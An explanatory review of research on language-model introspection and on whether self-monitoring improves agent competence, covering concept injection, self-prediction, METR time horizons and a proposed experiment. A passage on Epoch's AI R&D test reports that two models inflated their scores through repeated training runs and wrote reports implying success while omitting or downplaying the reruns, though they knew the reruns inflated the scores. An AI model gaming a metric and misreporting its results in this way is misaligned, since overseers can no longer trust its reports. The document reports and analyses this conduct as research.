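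Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence of introspection in 21 open models. They took pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. These probabilities show what a model has learned about grammar without relying on its answers to questions. They then asked the models directly which sentences were acceptable. If a model has access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. The answers showed no such difference. One model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but comparing a model with itself gave no improvement beyond that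 similarity. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

This raises a doubt about the earlier finding, because Llama and GPT-4o are not near-identical. Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does mainly because the two models have learned different associations, and a close relative of Llama might have done just as well. But the studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither found a clear advantage in models without self-prediction training. Song's models had no such training. Binder's models had each trained on 30,000 examples of self-prediction, and before that they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

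### When the input gives the answer away

Some apparent introspection requires no access to internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then labels new ones. Models did this well above chance, but simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well or better. In one version, the labels largely matched whether a sentence described something immoral, so a model could learn them from the meaning. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, though still computed from the activations, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

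The same thing happened with labels for how a model resolves a conflict between what it has learned and a claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B predicted its own label correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the two names (here "France" and "Rome") was correct 57% of the time.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection, but Singh and colleagues object to it for a different reason. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so a correct "yes" could mean either. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without intervening on its activations. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. The researchers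 couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because their activations are not available outside Anthropic.

One objection is that even a perfect detector of altered activations might not be introspecting. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, without representing anything about itself. This is a strong argument against counting detection as introspection in a rich sense, but it matters less for competence. A detector that also responds to unusual inputs is still useful if the agent then checks the cause. The agent would need to distinguish a strange document from altered activations only if they called for different responses, such as ignoring the document in the first case and restarting itself in the second.

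### Tracing the mechanism

Singh and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the models and cite a study by Uzay Macar and others, including Lindsey, as a first step. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of weak "evidence carriers" respond to different kinds of disturbances and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers held the gates at their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model correctly named the concept when forced to guess fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting and naming must depend largely on different mechanisms.

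Before post-training, the model could not tell injections from ordinary trials. It claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model family, the ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial appeared with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, but not with training to imitate good answers.

Models may also detect more than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations on every trial raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Low detection rates therefore partly reflect a trained tendency to answer "no".

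*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar arrangement in smaller models. The researchers altered the activations at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked which position had changed. Three models named the right position 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had preselected concepts that worked well. The models were also wrong in 11–37% of trials with no alteration, whereas Lindsey reported no errors in such trials.

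Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Thirty-two "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position.

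These results show that the reports depend on internal signals, but they don't resolve the objection about unusual input, since the same circuit might also respond to a strange prompt. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and not just a direct translation of the change into words. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call this ability introspection.

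Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to interpret such successes cautiously in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, then compared the model's answers with those of a probe trained on its activations.

| Stage of training | Probe finds the altered sentence | Model names it |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
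| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37% of the time even when the network's weights were random. The alteration was four times as large as a typical activation, so its effects were easy to detect. The model still had to learn to report it, but learning to report something so obvious doesn't imply a general ability to inspect its own reasoning. The result also depends heavily on where the alteration occurs. Making the same change a few layers later reduced the finished model's accuracy to 37.7%.

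### Something is wrong, but what?

Detecting an injected concept and naming it are also separate in two of the largest open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

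When the two models misnamed an injected concept, they gave common, concrete and pleasant words. A model with partial access to the concept should instead make related mistakes, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald also found that forcing the models to say the concept's name earlier in the conversation improved naming more than detection at every layer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may really sense that something has happened in their minds but make up the explanation.

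Part of Qwen's detection rate at some layers is probably just a tendency to say "yes", which weakens the evidence for a real detection signal. Under one injection setting, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it said "yes" more often to the actual detection question. Opus 4.1's correct answers don't refute Lederman and Mahowald, because the injected pattern itself makes the right word more likely.

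An alarm without content could still help an agent by prompting it to stop and check its work, but it wouldn't indicate what to check.

### Using a state without reporting it

Like animals, language models can use internal information that they can't report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. "Gregor Samsa", for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and a little about its price. The training data showed only which options were correct. Partway through training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones. When the researchers asked it to state the preferences as numbers, its answers correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices.

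With further training on choices alone, this second correlation rose to 0.83. By then, the model was using more of the same internal components to choose and to report, so the researchers could tell which models reported accurately without reading their reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never came to report accurately.

A model's current internal states can also affect its behaviour without appearing in its reports. When Lindsey injected "ocean" into Opus 4.1 in one trial, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Like the students who answered "Tide", it gave an answer shaped by a cue it didn't acknowledge.

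### Reporting a state without using it

Models also sometimes detect interference without resisting it. Zou and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injected patterns. According to Macar and colleagues, the best of these models reached 95.5% accuracy, but models that detected a pattern did not necessarily resist its influence. An agent like this could report that something was interfering with its judgement and still act on that judgement.

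An accurate report may not depend on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal signals such as the activity of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers changed a signal's value, the reports often failed to track the change, especially for signals in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the signal from other information that usually accompanies it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

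The delivery robot would show causal bypass if it reported its charge by counting kilometres instead of reading its gauge. Its reports would be accurate until someone fitted a half-empty battery. Causal bypass therefore fails when a state departs from its usual pattern, which is when an agent most needs to know about it. When Tang and colleagues included altered values in the training, the reports followed the signals much better and became more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. The training didn't carry over to neurons the model had not learned to report.

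No published experiment seems to have tested whether models that introspect more accurately also do better on long tasks. In the injection experiments, the model answers a question or two about a disturbance that a researcher has created, but never has to complete a task despite it. Binder and colleagues looked for wider benefits of learning to predict oneself, but found no clear improvement in abilities such as coordinating with copies of oneself. Their models also failed to predict the tone of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write. We would expect these failures if the models predict themselves by simulating an answer internally, since a model can simulate a word or two this way but not a whole review or hours of work.

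## Does better self-monitoring make language-model agents more competent?

The tasks that language-model agents can complete get longer every few months, but the agents are still bad at predicting whether they will succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that it would complete 64% of one set of software tasks and completed 27%. Yet as of January 2026, it had completed longer tasks than any other model in a widely used test of software skill. This is strong evidence against the claim that long tasks require accurate self-assessment. How much it shows depends on what the test measures and on how much its tasks help an agent with little self-knowledge.

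### Measuring long tasks

The test comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

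Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. METR leaves out jobs that split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few tasks this hard. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Since May it has warned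 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Equal multiples of time don't mean equal progress either. Fithian re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that moving from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

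OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the research tasks that the company's staff give to coding agents, which are closer to ordinary work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

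If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The agents do better than that. They may be noticing and repairing their errors, or the tasks may vary so much in difficulty that average success rates don't show the hourly risk within each task.

### What the tasks make easy

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. An agent can often check its own work against these criteria by running its code and reading the error messages. If a change doesn't work, it can easily undo the change and try again. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, so an agent that budgets its tokens badly is less likely to be penalized for it. Under these conditions, an agent that knows little about its own limits could complete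 many of the tasks by trying things until they worked.

Agents do worse when they have less of this help. METR found that they did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

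The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models that Hong (2026) later tested for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

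These results fit the idea that outside checks make up for poor self-monitoring. But tasks without clear tests also require more background knowledge and taste, and they are harder to train models on because they provide no automatic signal of success. Agents might do badly at such tasks even if they knew their own limits perfectly.

Some of the missing self-knowledge would also be easy to supply from outside. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If an agent faced an even mix of the two and forecast each task's chance of success as the success rate for that kind of task, it would reach an AUROC of 0.77 without examining any individual task. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 0.62 by studying each task before starting, although its tasks were all of one kind and so harder to tell apart.

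### Training an agent to predict its failures

To find out whether self-monitoring improves performance, researchers have to change an agent's self-monitoring and see whether its results change, because comparing different models or tasks can't show this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the model explores through text. After choosing each action, the model also wrote down the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

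During training, the model made six attempts at each task. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for an attempt that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, each step earned a reward for its forecast of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

A model's average reward is highest when its forecast equals the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, a forecast of 20% receives an average reward of 0.84, and a forecast of 80% receives 0.48. The study also tried several variants of this reward.

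Calibration improved, with the average gap between confidence and actual success falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that success was rare, since its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Discrimination is harder to measure, because the step number alone can predict the outcome. Suppose two attempts out of ten succeed after 10 steps, and the other eight fail after 50. Any step after the tenth must belong to a failure. A forecaster that uses only the step number, and lowers its confidence with every step, would have an AUROC of 0.9.

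Similarly, in ALFWorld, the step number had a higher AUROC over all steps (0.83 to 0.85) than the trained models' confidence (0.74 to 0.80). The study therefore analyzed the first three steps separately, where the step number was no better than guessing. Training raised the confidence AUROC on those steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the models had learned something that the step number couldn't provide.

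None of this made the agent better at its tasks. It succeeded in 20.1% of attempts before training and in 18.9% to 20.3% afterwards. It also didn't get better at choosing among whole tasks. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, its success rate would have been about 36% before training and 35% to 36% after.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. But the training also rewarded the agent for succeeding, so it may simply have learned to play better. The same reward had no such effect in ALFWorld.

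The agent had no way to use its forecasts, so we shouldn't conclude that they were useless. It could only choose its next action in the game, and couldn't stop, check its work or hand the task to someone else. If it had those options, just knowing which tasks it would fail could be valuable. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, knowing only which third each task belonged to would be enough to predict its success with an AUROC of 0.94.

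The study also found that, in recordings from ALFWorld, TextWorld and a simulated online shop, the untrained model's output probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. A developer could feed those probabilities to the harness without teaching the model to report anything.

### Letting an agent clear its own context

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, gave web-search agents more control over their context. As an agent searches, its context fills with old results and failed attempts, which make it reason less well. Many systems therefore compress the context at fixed intervals or when the window is nearly full. Zhu and colleagues instead gave the agent two tools and let it decide when to use them. One records its plan, its progress and the facts it has confirmed. The other clears the context and restarts the agent with only the task and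 those notes.

The baseline was a standard agent that had the same search and browsing tools but kept everything in one growing context. With this design instead, Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training, improved from 60.2% to 65.0% on 103 research questions and from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 harder ones. That is five more correct answers on the first set and 12 on the second. Qwen2.5-7B got worse because it often called the extra tools incorrectly.

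With training, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 19.4% to 42.8% on the first set. It also read far less text, averaging 136,000 tokens per attempt instead of 1,078,000, so extra computation while answering can't explain the gain. But Zhu and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples from Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with a standard agent that had no such training, so much of the improvement could come from having learned to search well.

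The context-clearing tool depends most on self-monitoring, since the agent must judge when its own memory has become too cluttered. The trained agent hardly used it, averaging 0.21 context resets per attempt, compared with 4.3 before training, so at least 79% of its attempts included no reset. Failed attempts had more than twice as many resets as successful ones, probably because a struggling agent accumulates more clutter. Most of the trained agent's gain must therefore have come from its training and its notes, which mainly describe the task rather than the agent's condition.

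In their ablations, Zhu and colleagues removed only parts of the training data, one at a time. Leaving out the maths examples, for instance, lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 39.9%. These tests don't show whether an agent that chooses when to reset does better than one that resets on a schedule.

In a smaller, qualitative test, the researchers falsified the agent's notes. When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When they changed a confirmed fact several steps later, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in its context. If it had cleared its context since recording the fact, it had nothing to compare the note with and never recovered.

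### Separating information from extra work

Agents can also use their own uncertainty to decide when to check something, ask for help or stop. To find out how much the uncertainty contributes, researchers need to compare these agents with agents that check equally often but at random.

Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 100 steps and can recheck only 20 steps. Rechecking 20 at random will find two errors on average. If the 20 steps it is least sure about contain six errors, rechecking those instead will find all six. The extra checking accounts for two of the six, and the agent's information about itself accounts for the other four. If a study compared these 20 rechecks with none, all six would appear to come from self-monitoring.

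By this standard, the evidence is mixed. Using gpt-oss-120b's forecasts to choose which maths answers to correct added very little benefit beyond that of the extra computation. Searching for bugs made coding agents' reviews less overconfident, but the search also used extra computation.

The models' internal information made a clearer difference when Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose a model setting for each maths problem, although an outside program acted on that information. BAGEN's early-stopping rule also used a model's forecasts to save tokens, although a fixed token limit might have saved some of them. In the contract experiment, the models that earned more had seen the results of their earlier contracts, so their gain began with outside feedback.

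### When no test corrects the agent

Open-ended research offers few such checks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their inventions with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success.

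The agents did have a score to aim for, but they inflated it by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best results. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Sol didn't mention the reruns in its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Epoch's researchers had to check every claim themselves.

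The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models left this out of their conclusions, so poor self-knowledge doesn't seem to explain the omission, and a more accurate internal signal might have changed nothing. A harness that logged every run and reported the average would have removed most of the benefit of rerunning.

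Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, faced a decision where self-knowledge could have helped more. It showed signs of having memorised the human method from its training data and tried to implement the method, but gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method works, the problem was probably in the model's implementation or its experiments.

A researcher deciding when to give up on a method needs to know how often their own implementations are faulty. Suppose an agent thinks a method has a 70% chance of being sound, and three independent attempts to make it work all fail. If the agent implements sound methods correctly 90% of the time, the chance that this one is sound drops to 0.2%, and it should move on. If it implements them correctly only half the time, the chance is still 23%, and another attempt may be worthwhile. An overconfident agent will attribute failures to the method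 when its own code is at fault. Whether Fable 5.1 reasoned this way is unknown, but no ready-made test could have shown whether the method or its code was at fault.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would give identical agents different information about themselves and keep everything else the same. The harness could show each agent two readings after every step: how many tokens it has left, and how likely its current attempt is to succeed, as estimated by a probe. The agents would fall into three groups:

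- **Accurate.** The agent sees its own readings.
- **Absent.** It sees a neutral message of the same length.
- **False.** It sees readings from another agent's attempt at a different task, taken at the same step.

The ALFWorld results are the reason to match the false readings by step. Matched readings would still reflect how far along a typical agent is at that point, so any advantage of the accurate readings would have to come from information about the particular attempt. Token budgets should also vary between attempts, or an agent could work out how many tokens it has left by counting its steps.

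Every group would have the same total number of tokens for a batch of tasks, and the same options to continue, recheck a step, use tokens to get help, or stop. Tokens an agent saved by abandoning a hopeless task would go towards the next one. The score would be the value of all correct work, minus a penalty for wrong results the agent presented as finished.

The tasks would be chains of 4, 16 or 64 similar steps, each depending on the one before. Half the chains would have a test after every step, and the other half would have only one test, at the end. If self-monitoring matters because outside feedback arrives too late, accurate readings should help most in the long chains with one final test.

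| Result in the long chains | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accurate readings help and false ones do harm | The agent relies on the information, and it is useful |
| Accurate and false readings help equally | The reminder to take stock helps, whatever it contains |
| All three groups do equally well | The agent ignores the readings, already has the information or doesn't need it |

The first result would show that the readings are useful, but not that the agent needs them. Testing whether it needs them would mean training a separate copy of the model in each condition, as with the robot's battery gauge. None of these readings requires the agent itself to make forecasts. To test forecasting, a further group could see the same token count plus a prediction of how many tokens each of its options would use.

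The experiment would also need enough tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and accurate readings help it catch and repair half its errors.

| Steps in the chain | Success without readings | Success with accurate readings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 61% | 79% |
| 64 | 14% | 38% |

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the researchers would need about 400 chains per group to detect the difference at four steps, but only about 50 at 64 steps. Even 50 is more than the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer that METR had in January 2026. Running the same few tasks many times would help less than it seems, because an agent tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task. Retraining would probably cost far more than running the chains, so a first version could use small open models if they first learned to use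 the options reliably.
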